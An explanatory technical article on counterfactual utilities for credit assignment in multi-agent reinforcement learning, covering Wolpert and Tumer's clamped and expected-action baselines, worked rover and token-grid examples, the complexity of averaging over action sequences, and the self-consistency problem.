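# Computing Counterfactual Utilities for Multi-Step Action Sequences: Intractability, Self-Consistency and Short-Horizon Approximations

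## What a counterfactual utility is and what it is for

A counterfactual utility is a score for one member of a team. It equals the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that member had acted differently, so it measures how much the member's behaviour contributed. Engineers use such scores to train groups of computer programs that share one goal. The programs might route packets through a data network, or steer rovers collecting rocks on Mars, where the designer cares only about the rocks' total scientific value.

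Each program in such a group is an agent that picks an action, receives a number, and changes its later choices to raise that number. This trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. The designer starts with a single number, the team utility G, which rates the whole team's behaviour over an episode (one complete run of the task). If ten rovers bring back rocks worth 40 points, the total doesn't show which rovers helped, which idled and which took rocks that another would have picked up anyway. Credit assignment is the job of dividing a shared result among the team's members.

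The idea took its present form at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer asked what each agent should maximise so that G, which they call world utility, comes out high. Their first answer compared G with what it would have been had the agent never existed. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) derived a second version that compares the agent's action with its average action, and *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, 2002) applied both to agents that act over many steps. Economists already had similar ideas in Vickrey tolls and the Groves mechanism, which charge people for the effects of their choices on others. But economists must work with people who have their own preferences and may hide them, while the designer of a team of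 programs can choose the programs' preferences.

### Why the team's own score teaches slowly

If every agent receives the team score G as its own, an agent can raise its score only by raising the team's. But G also depends on what the other agents do, and in a large team their actions cause nearly all of the changes in G.

Suppose one action adds one point more to G than another, and each of 100 teammates, still exploring, adds or subtracts a point at random. The teammates' sum has a standard deviation of 10 points, ten times the effect the agent is trying to detect. To reduce the standard error of its comparison to half a point, the agent has to try each action about 800 times. With ten teammates, it would have to try each about 80 times. The problem is harder with real teammates because they are learning too, so the early samples become outdated while the agent collects the later ones.

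Simulations show the same pattern. Tumer and colleagues had agents move around a grid and pick up tokens of different value, with G the total value collected. Ten agents that received G as their reward learned, but slowly. A hundred agents on a larger grid had even more difficulty. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert compare rewarding agents with G to paying employees in stock options, which encourages them to help the company, but in a big company nobody can see how their own work affects the share price.

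Rewarding each agent only for the tokens it picks up would give a much cleaner signal. Tumer and colleagues tried that too, and the ten agents competed so much for the most valuable tokens that the team did worse than if it had moved at random. A usable score therefore has to rise and fall with G and respond mainly to the agent's own actions.

### Subtracting a baseline

Write *a* for the agent's own action and *o* for everything the other agents do, so that the team utility is G(a, o). A counterfactual utility then has the form

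U(a, o) = G(a, o) − B(o)

where B is the baseline. The baseline may depend on the others' actions in any way at all, but it must not depend on the action the agent took. Now let the agent switch from a to a′ while the others carry on as before:

U(a′, o) − U(a, o) = [G(a′, o) − B(o)] − [G(a, o) − B(o)]

= G(a′, o) − G(a, o)

The baseline cancels when the agent switches actions, so any switch that raises U raises G by the same amount, and vice versa. A utility is *factored* when a change in the agent's own action raises it if and only if that change raises G, so every utility of this form is factored. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, showed that the factored utilities are exactly the strictly increasing transformations of G, where the transformation may differ from one *o* to the next. Subtracting a baseline is one of the simplest of these transformations.

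Learning may end in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve its own score by changing only its own action. If the utilities are factored, no single agent's change can then improve G either. The outcome can still be bad, because G might rise only if two agents switch together, and a factored utility gives neither a reason to switch first.

G itself is factored, with a baseline of zero, so this property alone cannot tell a good baseline from a useless one. The second property is *learnability*: how strongly an agent's utility responds to its own actions compared with the actions of others. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it for a pair of actions as a ratio:

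learnability = (difference between the mean of U under one action and under the other) ÷ √(average variance of U while the agent's action stays fixed)

The numerator is the signal, and the denominator is the noise from the teammates. (The 2001 paper minimises the inverse idea, "opacity".) A score with infinite learnability would not depend on the teammates at all. In general, no factored utility can be infinitely learnable, because the best action for G often depends on what the teammates are doing, and the agent's score has to reflect that.

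Two baselines dominate the literature. The *clamped utility* replaces the agent's action with one fixed in advance, c:

clamped utility = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

When c is a null action such as staying at home, the baseline is the team's result without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer named this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees his town as it would be had he never been born. The *expected-action utility* averages over everything the agent might have done:

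expected-action utility = G(a, o) − Σ p(a′) G(a′, o)

The sum runs over all the agent's available actions, including the one it took, and p(a′) is the probability that the agent chooses a′. Wolpert and Tumer call this utility the Aristocrat Utility. Neither baseline changes when the agent's actual action changes, so both utilities are factored.

### A worked example

Suppose that two rovers act for one step. Each can go North, where there is a sample worth 10, go South, where there is a sample worth 6, or stay at home. The team can collect each sample only once, so if both rovers go North, G is 10. Rover 1 goes North half the time, goes South a quarter of the time and stays at home a quarter of the time. The clamped utility compares rover 1's action with staying at home.

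| Rover 2 does | Rover 1 does | G | Clamped utility of rover 1 | Expected-action utility of rover 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| North | South | 16 | 6 | 4.5 |
| North | Home | 10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| South | North | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| South | South | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| South | Home | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| Home | North | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Home | South | 6 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 | −6.5 |

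In the first row, both rovers have gone North. Without rover 1 the team would still have had 10 points, so the clamped utility is 10 − 10 = 0. The expected-action baseline is ½ × 10 + ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 10 = 11.5, so rover 1 scores 10 − 11.5 = −1.5, meaning it did slightly worse for the team than its usual mixture of actions. Within each block of three rows, where rover 2's action is the same, all three scores rank rover 1's actions identically, as factoredness requires.

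The scores differ in how noisy they are. Suppose rover 2 picks each of its actions a third of the time, and rover 1 is comparing North with South. On average, North scores 2.67 points more than South under all three scores. Dividing this difference by the noise gives a learnability of 0.72 for G, 0.74 for the clamped utility and 0.90 for the expected-action utility, so with one teammate G is hardly worse than the clamped utility. Adding the 100 randomly behaving agents from before, each contributing its own point to G independently of the rovers, lowers G's learnability to 0.25. The two counterfactual utilities stay at 0.74 and 0.90 because the agents' contributions appear in both G and the baselines, so the subtraction removes them.

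In a real team, contributions overlap, so the cancellation is only partial. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* makes the same argument for the general case, that the signal is the same for G and for a difference utility and the expected gain comes from a much smaller denominator.

### Why average over the agent's actions?

The expected-action utility did best in the example, and Wolpert and Tumer argue that it should do best in general. They showed in 2001 that, under what they call "usually benign approximations", it has the lowest expected opacity of all utilities of the form G minus a baseline. Later papers restate this as the highest learnability.

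The reason is easiest to see when the teammates choose their actions independently of the agent. No baseline can then alter the signal, since B(o) has the same mean whatever the agent does. Everything turns on the noise. Write M(o) for the average of G over the agent's own actions, weighted by their probabilities. A few lines of algebra split the average variance of G − B into two parts:

average variance = (a part that does not involve B) + variance of (B − M)

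The second part is zero when B equals M or differs from it by a constant. M is the expected-action baseline. In the rover example, the first part is 8.7. The second part is 5.1 using G with no baseline, 4.4 clamping rover 1 to home, and 15.1 clamping it to South. A fixed action can therefore be a poor substitute for the average, since clamping to South is much worse than subtracting nothing.

The general claim comes with conditions, and they matter for everything that follows.

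- The competition includes only utilities of the form G minus a baseline. A factored utility of some other shape could in principle do better.
- The formal derivation needs more than independence. Wolpert assumes that changing the utility merely shifts and stretches the distribution of values the agent sees under each action, and he compares this to the Gaussian assumption behind a standard method in statistics, Fisher's linear discriminant. He also has to assume that an agent chooses better when the values it sees under two actions lie further apart. That is a mild premise about learning algorithms, but it is a premise.
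- The scale has to suit the learner. Many agents choose actions at random with a bias towards high-scoring ones, and the size of the scores sets the strength of that bias. Tumer and Wolpert accordingly promise better choices only for an "appropriately rescaled" utility.
- The probabilities in the baseline must be the agent's current ones, and these shift as soon as the agent starts learning from the utility.

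The quantity the theorem optimises also differs from the one a designer wants. Low opacity is necessary for an agent to choose well consistently, but it is not formally sufficient. Wolpert and Tumer say their bounds are usually tight in practice, which is an empirical claim that needs experimental support.

One of the better experiments is Tumer and Wolpert's test on faulty measuring devices. Each device has its own fixed error, and the task is to choose a subset whose average error is as close to zero as possible. One agent per device decides whether to include it. With 100 agents and 1,000 runs per method, agents that received G had difficulty learning, and agents that received the expected-action utility did best. A greedy search, which proposed new subsets and kept the improvements, performed better than the first group and worse than the second. The gap between greedy search and the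 expected-action agents grew with team size, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000 agents. Only the expected-action agents gained more from the extra devices than random selection did.

This is good evidence for the theorem in the kind of setting it addresses, but the test is about as easy as possible for the expected-action utility. Each agent has two actions and acts once per round, so the baseline requires the value of G for only two alternatives.

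### From one action to a sequence

Most tasks take more than one step. A rover drives for an hour before it reaches a rock, and G rates the whole trip. Tumer and colleagues handle this by letting G depend on the full history of the system, which they call its worldline. The agent's single action then becomes an action sequence s, the list of everything it does from the first step of the episode to the last, and *o* becomes the action sequences of all the other agents. The formula keeps its shape:

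expected-action utility = G(s, o) − Σ P(s′) G(s′, o)

The sum is now over every sequence the agent could have followed, and P(s′) is the probability that its policy (the rule that gives its action probabilities in each situation) would have produced that sequence. The clamped utility likewise subtracts G for one fixed sequence. Neither baseline depends on the sequence the agent actually followed, so the same two-line cancellation applies.

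Suppose the two rovers have two moves each. Rover 2 stays at home and then goes South, while rover 1 goes North with probability ½ at each step, regardless of what it did before. Rover 1 has nine possible sequences. Five of them visit North at least once and bring G to 16. The other four leave G at 6, because rover 2 collects the southern sample either way. The chance of visiting North at least once is ¾, so the baseline is ¾ × 16 + ¼ × 6 = 13.5. Rover 1's utility is therefore 16 − 13.5 = 2.5 for a sequence that includes North and 6 − 13.5 = −7.5 for any other sequence.

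This calculation assumes that rover 2 repeats the moves it actually made. Over a single simultaneous step the assumption is harmless, because rover 2 had no chance to react. Over two steps it may be wrong, because rover 2 might have gone North itself after seeing rover 1 stay at home. The guarantee that U and G rise together therefore holds only for changes to an agent's sequence that would not have led its teammates to act differently.

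## Why the number of action sequences explodes, and when that matters

The expected-action baseline for a whole episode averages G over every action sequence the agent could have followed. Tumer and colleagues called this average "impossible to compute" because there are too many sequences. Their agents could move up, down, left or right at each step, so ten steps allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and every further step multiplies the number by four. But the average can sometimes be computed without listing every sequence, including in the grid task they were studying.

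### How many sequences there are

A million sequences would still be manageable for a computer today. If ten agents each needed a million values of G after each of 1,000 training episodes, they would need about 10¹⁰ values in all. Tumer and Agogino (2002) ran the same task with longer episodes, of 20 and 32 steps, in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. At a billion values of G per second, listing every sequence to get one baseline for one agent would take 18 minutes for 20 steps and about 585 years for 32.

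| Grid | Agents | Steps | Sequences of one agent | Joint sequences of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 10 | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁶ | 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 20 × 20 | 40 | 20 | 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 4⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁴⁸¹ |
| 32 × 32 | 100 | 32 | 4³² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4³²⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹²⁶ |

The single-agent count applies when the baseline keeps the other agents' actual moves fixed, because each alternative sequence then produces exactly one team history. The expected-action utility uses this count.

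If the teammates react to what the agent does, the number of possible histories depends on how they react. Teammates that follow deterministic rules still produce one history for each of the agent's sequences, though finding it requires simulating their responses. Teammates that choose partly at random, as agents do while they explore, can respond to the same sequence in many ways, so any combination of moves might occur. Ten agents that each choose among four actions at each of ten steps make 100 choices, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ joint sequences.

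### Averaging without a list

In the earlier example of two rovers with two moves each, rover 1 went North with probability ½ at each step, and listing its nine sequences gave a ¾ chance of visiting North at least once. We can get the same answer by tracking only the probability that the rover has not yet been North, which starts at 1 and halves with each move, reaching ¼ after two. With ten moves, the rover has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, but this method takes only ten halvings. The chance of never visiting North is then 1/1,024, so if rover 2 still collects the southern sample, the baseline is 6 + 10 × 1,023/1,024, or about 15.99.

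The shortcut works because histories merge. Two sequences that bring the rover to the same situation with the same number of steps left have the same possible futures, so one calculation serves both. Backward recursion, also called dynamic programming, turns this into a general method. Write V_k(x) for the average total reward still to come when the agent is in state x with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to come, so V_0(x) = 0. For every larger k,

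V_k(x) = Σ π(a | x) × [r(x, a) + V_{k−1}(x′)]

The sum runs over the available actions a, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy picks a in state x, r(x, a) is the immediate reward, and x′ is the next state. If the next state is random, the formula also averages over the possible x′. The calculation works backward from the last step to the first. On a grid of 32 × 32 squares with four moves and 32 steps, it adds up 32 × 1,024 × 4 = 131,072 terms, while a list of all action sequences would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries.

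The method requires rewards that add up over the steps. The state must also contain enough information that, once it is known, the reward, the next state and the agent's action probabilities do not depend on how the agent got there. The state can include the step number without adding computation, so the calculation can look up the teammates' recorded moves by step, provided that the agent's actions would not change those moves.

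Exact calculation can thus be possible even when the number of trajectories grows exponentially. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) cite this growth as one reason credit assignment over long periods is so noisy. They nevertheless use dynamic programming to compute exact policy gradients, the directions in which to adjust a policy to raise its average reward. They use these gradients to measure the errors of their own estimates.

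### The token grid worked through

The token-collecting task doesn't meet the conditions for backward recursion as it stands. An agent removes the token from a square when it enters, so a second visit earns nothing and the reward depends on where the whole team has been before. Adding the set of remaining tokens to the state would fix this, but with a token on each of 1,024 squares, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, far more than the number of sequences.

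There is a better way, and it starts from the formula for G. Tumer and Agogino write the team utility as a sum over squares:

G = Σ value(x) × min(1, visits to x)

The visits include those of all agents at all steps. It makes no difference to G who collects a token or when.

Now keep the teammates' paths fixed. If a teammate visits square x, the square contributes its full value to G whatever the agent does. If no teammate visits it, it contributes its value only when the agent goes there. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another, as visits to neighbouring squares certainly do. The expected-action baseline is therefore

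baseline = Σ value(x) over squares that teammates visit + Σ value(x) × P(the agent visits x) over the remaining squares

The only quantity still needed is the probability that the agent visits each square at least once. To find it for a given square, we can make the square an absorbing state, meaning that an agent that enters it stays there until the episode ends. The probability that the agent is on that square at the end then equals the probability that it would have visited the square at some point under the real rules.

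In this example of the procedure, the agent starts on square 3 of a five-square corridor and moves left or right with equal probability for four steps. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The token is on square 5, which is made absorbing. Each row of the table is computed from the one above it by splitting each square's probability equally between the two moves.

| After step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
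|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 0 | 3/8 |

The agent reaches the token with probability 3/8. Listing all 16 sequences gives the same answer, since six of them reach square 5. If no teammate visits the token, and it is worth 8 points, the token adds 3 points to the baseline.

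The last column also gives the probability of a visit by the end of each step. These probabilities are useful because Tumer and Agogino split each utility into one reward per step, which suits their learning method. They point out that these rewards depend on an average over a set of sequences that grows exponentially with the step number. The absorbing-square calculation computes the averages for all steps in one pass.

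On the 32 × 32 grid, one step of the calculation passes probability from each of 1,024 squares in four directions, which takes 4,096 operations. An episode of 32 steps takes 131,072. Repeating this for each of the 1,024 squares brings the total to about 1.3 × 10⁸ operations, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sequences. On the 20 × 20 grid with 20 steps, the total is 12.8 million operations, compared with 1.1 × 10¹² sequences. On the smallest grid, which Tumer and colleagues used to illustrate the problem, it is 400,000 compared with 1,048,576, so the method saves little there and has a large advantage only in longer episodes.

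The visit probabilities depend only on the agent's own policy, so one table of them works for any paths the teammates take. The table has to be recalculated whenever the policy changes. For 100 agents whose policies change after each of 1,000 episodes, this takes about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations, or nearly four hours at a billion operations per second. In 2002, adding this to a simulation would have been possible but computationally heavy.

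The calculation assumes that an agent's moves depend only on its position, and perhaps on the step number. The agents in the 2002 experiments nearly satisfy this assumption, because each observed its own grid coordinates and reward but not the tokens or the other agents. Since agents could not see each other, an agent's teammates could not have changed course within an episode in response to its moves, so keeping their paths fixed is also accurate.

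The exception is learning during the episode. Q-learning, the method the agents used, normally adjusts the policy after every move, so a token collected at step 3 can change the agent's choice at step 4. Updating the policies only between episodes removes this dependence and would have made the exact baseline computable for the task that prompted the claim of impossibility. The baseline's probabilities would still change as the agent learned from it.

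### What brings the explosion back

A sensible rover would look at which rocks are left before deciding where to go. Once the policy depends on the remaining tokens, two sequences merge only if they bring the agent to the same square with the same tokens gone. Some still do, such as sequences in which the agent moves back and forth over squares it has already emptied. But most differences between paths change which tokens remain, so the number of situations to track can grow almost as fast as the number of sequences. The absorbing-square method also fails, because the agent's chance of reaching one square depends on what it has collected on all the others.

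Teammates that react to the agent have a similar effect. The calculation can no longer treat their paths as fixed in advance, so it has to track everyone's position at once. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 100² = 10,000 joint positions and 16 joint moves, so if the remaining tokens don't influence their choices, ten steps of recursion take 1.6 million operations. Each further agent multiplies the number of joint positions by 100. Ten agents have 10²⁰ joint positions, and 100 agents on the 32 × 32 grid have about 10³⁰¹. The exact calculation is therefore practical for two reacting agents but impractical for ten, unless the problem has further structure to exploit.

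Whether the calculation is manageable also depends on the form of the team utility. The token task was manageable because G is a sum over squares. If the team instead scored only by bringing back a complete set of m particular tokens, the calculation would have to track which of them the agent had already collected, multiplying the number of states by 2ᵐ. A set of ten tokens on the 32 × 32 grid gives about a million states, and the recursion takes 1.3 × 10⁸ operations, the same as before. A set of 50 gives about 10¹⁸ states.

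A utility that doesn't add up over steps can still be practical to compute. If G is the value of the single best token the team finds, the calculation only has to store the best value so far, which is one of at most 1,024 possible values. The amount of computation depends on how much information about the past must be stored, so a long episode with little to store can take less computation than a short one with a lot.

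In the worst case, every action sequence leads to a different state. Meulemans and colleagues observe that tasks with camera images, continuous quantities or hidden information often come close to this. They built an artificial branching task in which they could control how many branches led to shared states, and used it to test an older method that credits an action according to how much more likely it made the state that followed. With no shared states, the method's estimates were as noisy as those of REINFORCE, a basic method that credits each action with all the reward that comes after it. The noise fell as the branches shared more states.

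Their own method credits an action for making a *reward* more likely, regardless of the exact state in which the reward came. This treats many states as one and so restores some of the merging. The experiment measured noise in sampled estimates rather than the computation needed for an exact calculation, but both problems arise when every sequence ends in a different situation, because we can then learn little about other sequences from what happens after one.

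### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow in the worst case. Applying its results here requires distinguishing between evaluating a given policy, which means working out how well it does on average, and searching through all possible policies for the best one. A counterfactual baseline requires only evaluation, because the agent already has a policy and the baseline averages over what that policy might have done.

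The classes in the table below are, roughly in order of difficulty:

- P, the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem's description;
- NP, those where it can check a proposed solution in such a time;
- PP, those that come down to whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases have some property;
- PSPACE, those that need only a moderate amount of memory but perhaps a very long time;
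- NEXP, those where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

| Problem | Evaluating a given policy | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, description lists every state | Within P | P-complete, or NP-complete if the plan must be small |
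| One agent, yes-or-no facts describe the state, plan has no loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete (guess a plan, then solve a PP problem to check it) |
| The same, plan has loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | At most exponential time | NEXP-complete |
| One agent, continuous states, at most k changes to a recorded action sequence | One replay of the episode for each sequence | NP-hard |

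The results about plans come from *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998). The paper defines a plan's value as the probability that it reaches a goal, and requires the plan to be no larger than the description of the problem. Evaluating a plan is easy if the description lists every state, and the proof uses the same kind of recursion as the one above. But many problems have a much shorter description. In the paper's sandcastle example, two facts (whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle) define four states. Twenty such facts define over a million states, and the 32 × 32 token grid has one fact for each of its 1,024 tokens.

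Evaluation is then PP-complete, even for a plan that is just a fixed list of actions. The proof needs only one action, so evaluation can be hard even when the episode is short. The action sets the n true-or-false variables of a logical formula at random and checks whether the formula holds. The plan succeeds more than half the time exactly when most of the 2ⁿ possible settings satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is known to be PP-complete.

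This theorem is consistent with the fast calculation on the token grid, because it implies only that some problems with short descriptions are hard to evaluate. The grid is easy because neither the policies nor the teammates respond to the tokens, and G is a sum over squares. The hardness also depends on PP containing problems outside P, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The theorem concerns exact answers, so it doesn't rule out a good estimate from random samples.

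When every state is listed, limiting a plan's size makes a good one harder to find. A small plan has to use the same action in several different states, and it is difficult to choose these shared actions without making the plan worse.

The search is much harder still for teams. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) studies agents that share one reward but each see only their own observations. An agent's policy has to give an action for every history of observations the agent might have. With two possible observations per step, ten steps produce 2,046 such histories, and with four actions a single agent has 4²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, a number with 1,232 digits.

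Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given total reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. They assumed that the horizon is smaller than the number of states and that each probability and reward in the description takes a constant number of bits. If the agents' observations together always reveal the full state, their proof needs at least three agents. The 2002 journal version lowered this to two, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no algorithm can solve all these problems in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

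Their proof shows that finding a good policy can be much harder than evaluating one. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a square board can be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position on the board and name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. To never lose a point, both agents must use the same complete and correct tiling as their policy. For a board of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, choosing the positions takes only 40 steps, but a policy has to specify a tile for each of the 1,048,576 squares. Checking a given pair of tilings takes about three million comparisons, while finding a correct pair may require searching an astronomical number of possibilities.

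A designer who needs a baseline has to evaluate a policy, which is like checking a tiling. In general, this can still take a lot of computation. The method that Bernstein and colleagues use to evaluate a joint policy goes through exponentially many observation sequences. But their NEXP result is about searching for a policy, so it isn't evidence that counterfactual utilities are equally hard to compute.

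The same distinction matters for a result closer to counterfactuals. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) examines which changes to a past series of decisions would have led to the best outcome. To keep the luck of the original episode the same, the paper models each new state as a function of the old state, the action and a random disturbance, and assumes that one can recover the disturbance exactly from the recorded data. Replaying the episode with different actions and the same disturbances then gives one definite outcome, and the computation for a replay grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

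Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that finding the best sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions is NP-hard when the states are continuous. Their setting has a finite horizon, a finite set of actions, rewards that add up over steps, and dynamics in which similar states lead to similar next states and rewards. For discrete states, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) had already given a polynomial-time method based on dynamic programming. That method does not carry over to continuous states because a continuous state can depend on the entire series of actions that led to it, so listing the reachable states amounts to listing the sequences. The theorem covers only the search for the best sequence, but computing an exact average over sequences would run into the same problem.

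A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their search method on hospital records of patients with sepsis, where doctors chose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses every four hours. Changing at most three decisions in a 12-decision episode allows 3,079,585 different sequences. The method uses the similarity assumption to put an upper limit on the reward still attainable from each point, and explores the most promising branches first. On average, it did as much work as searching a tree with about 7,355 end points, although in the worst case it could still have to search every sequence.

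## Why an agent's utility and its behaviour depend on each other

Even a designer who can compute the expected-action baseline exactly has a further difficulty, because the probabilities in it change as the agent learns. Wolpert and Tumer named this the self-consistency problem. It arises in four steps:

1. The designer takes the agent's current action probabilities p and computes the baseline Σ p(a′) G(a′, o).
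2. The agent receives G minus this baseline as its score and learns from it.
3. Learning changes the agent's probabilities from p to p′.
4. An agent with probabilities p′ has a different expected-action utility, with the baseline Σ p′(a′) G(a′, o). The score the agent learned from is therefore out of date.

Recomputing the baseline leads back to the first step. To state when the process can stop, write U_p for the utility whose baseline uses the probabilities p, and L(U) for the probabilities that the agent ends up with after learning from a utility U. The utility and the behaviour agree when

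p = L(U_p)

A solution of this equation is a fixed point, because another round of learning leaves it unchanged. The learning method and the other agents affect whether a fixed point exists, how many there are, and whether learning reaches one.

A utility with an out-of-date baseline is still factored, so the agent's incentives stay aligned with the team's. But the agent loses some of the noise reduction that made the expected-action utility attractive, and it can lose much more if it compares scores from different times.

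### When the baseline cancels

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, which give G = 0, 6 and 10 while its teammates' behaviour stays fixed. At any one moment, the baseline is the same for all three actions, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking.

The same holds for softmax, a common rule for choosing actions at random with a bias towards high scores. Softmax makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(U/T), where the temperature T controls the strength of the bias, and a low temperature means that the agent nearly always picks the best-scoring action. With a baseline B,

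p(a) = exp[(G(a) − B)/T] ÷ Σ exp[(G(a′) − B)/T] = exp[G(a)/T] ÷ Σ exp[G(a′)/T]

The baseline B contributes the same factor, exp(−B/T), to every term, so it cancels and the new probabilities don't depend on the old ones. The equation p = L(U_p) therefore has exactly one solution, which the agent reaches in a single update. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69, and the baseline is 8.4.

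Teammates that act at random don't change this, provided that their actions don't depend on the agent's.

### When old scores mislead

Most learners try one action, store the result and compare it later with results for other actions, by which time the baseline may have changed.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
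| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | 0.7 |

Each row ranks the actions correctly. But suppose the agent tries B early, under the first set of probabilities, and stores a score of 4.4. Later, when it chooses C 90% of the time, it scores C again and stores 0.7. It now prefers B because 4.4 is higher than 0.7, even though B is worth four points less to the team than C.

Under the expected-action utility, an action's score tends to approach zero as the agent settles on that action, because the baseline approaches the value of G for it. Any other action that still has a positive score from earlier then looks better.

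The mistake can correct itself, but slowly. If the agent switches to choosing B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, the baseline becomes 5.9 and B scores only 0.1. An agent that moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards each new score has to try B 19 times before its stored value for B drops from 4.4 to below 0.7. If the agent had stored G instead, its values of 6 and 10 would have stayed correct as long as its teammates didn't change.

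For a single step, the agent could easily fix this by updating all three stored values together from one row of the table, since computing the baseline already requires G for all three actions. For whole action sequences, the same fix would require scoring every sequence, which is usually impractical.

Another partial remedy is to give old scores less weight. In the experiment on faulty measuring devices, the agents estimated each action's value as a weighted average of its past scores, with weights that shrank exponentially with age. Tumer and Wolpert did this because the other agents keep changing their moves, but it also reduces the influence of old baselines. But this remedy works only if the agent keeps trying the action. If B has only one stored score, that score gets all the weight, no matter how old it is.

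Agents with the expected-action utility did best in that experiment, so storing scores doesn't necessarily ruin the method. But the experiment doesn't isolate the self-consistency problem, because Tumer and Wolpert's definition of the average allows arbitrary weights on the agent's actions, and these need not match the agent's current probabilities.

The theoretical case for the utility has a related gap. Wolpert compares two utilities on the same training data and shows when one separates good actions from bad ones more clearly. But an agent with a different utility behaves differently and so collects different data. To conclude that the clearer utility leads to better choices, he must assume that the data gathered with it will not cancel its advantage. He says this is typically true but does not prove it. The data can be worse, for example, if it contains scores stored under different baselines.

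### When the other agents learn too

So far the teammates' behaviour has stayed fixed. If they also learn, each agent's best response depends on the others' probabilities, and there can be several consistent solutions.

Suppose that two agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let p and q be the probabilities that they choose the first action. On average, the first action earns agent 1 q points, and the second earns it 1 − q. With softmax at a temperature of 0.25, the two agents are consistent with each other when

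p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−4(2q − 1)]) and q = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−4(2p − 1)])

These equations have three solutions, in which both probabilities are about 0.98, exactly 0.5 or about 0.02. The 0.5 solution is unstable. If both agents start at 0.55 and update repeatedly, their probabilities rise through 0.60, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93 towards 0.98. If they start at 0.45, they end up near 0.02. At temperatures above 0.5, only the 0.5 solution remains, but the agents match only half the time.

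They may also never settle. Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.9 and agent 2 at 0.1, and both update at the same time. Each adapts to what the other was doing, so they swap preferences at every update and end up matching only about 4% of the time. If they took turns, the first to update would switch to the other's preference, and they would soon match.

Having several solutions does no harm here because the two stable ones are equally good. But if matching on the second action earns only 0.8 points, a solution in which each agent chooses it about 94% of the time is still stable. The team then averages 0.71 points, compared with 0.96 in the better solution. Both solutions satisfy the equations, so self-consistency does not guarantee a good result.

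Two agents that received G itself would have the same three solutions, because the baseline cancels from each agent's softmax rule as before. A method that removes the circular dependence between an agent's utility and its own probabilities therefore still leaves the circular dependence between the agents.

### How later choices affect the value of earlier ones

In a one-step task, the agent's policy affects the baseline but not the value of G for a given action. In a multi-step task, it affects both, because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards.

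Suppose a rover can either sample a nearby rock worth 4 points or drive to a ridge, where it chooses between a rock worth 10 and an empty site. If it picks the ridge rock a quarter of the time, driving is worth 2.5 points on average and the nearby rock is the better choice. If it picks the ridge rock 90% of the time, driving is worth 9. Subtracting a common baseline can't remove this dependence, because the later choice changes the value of driving but not the value of sampling the nearby rock. The rover may also get stuck, because while driving looks worse, it seldom visits the ridge and has little opportunity to learn which site to choose there.

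With one agent and fixed teammates, we can still find a consistent policy by working backward. The choice at the ridge comes last, so it doesn't depend on any later choice. With softmax at a temperature of 4, the rover picks the rock there with probability 0.92. Driving is then worth 9.2 points, so the rover drives 79% of the time.

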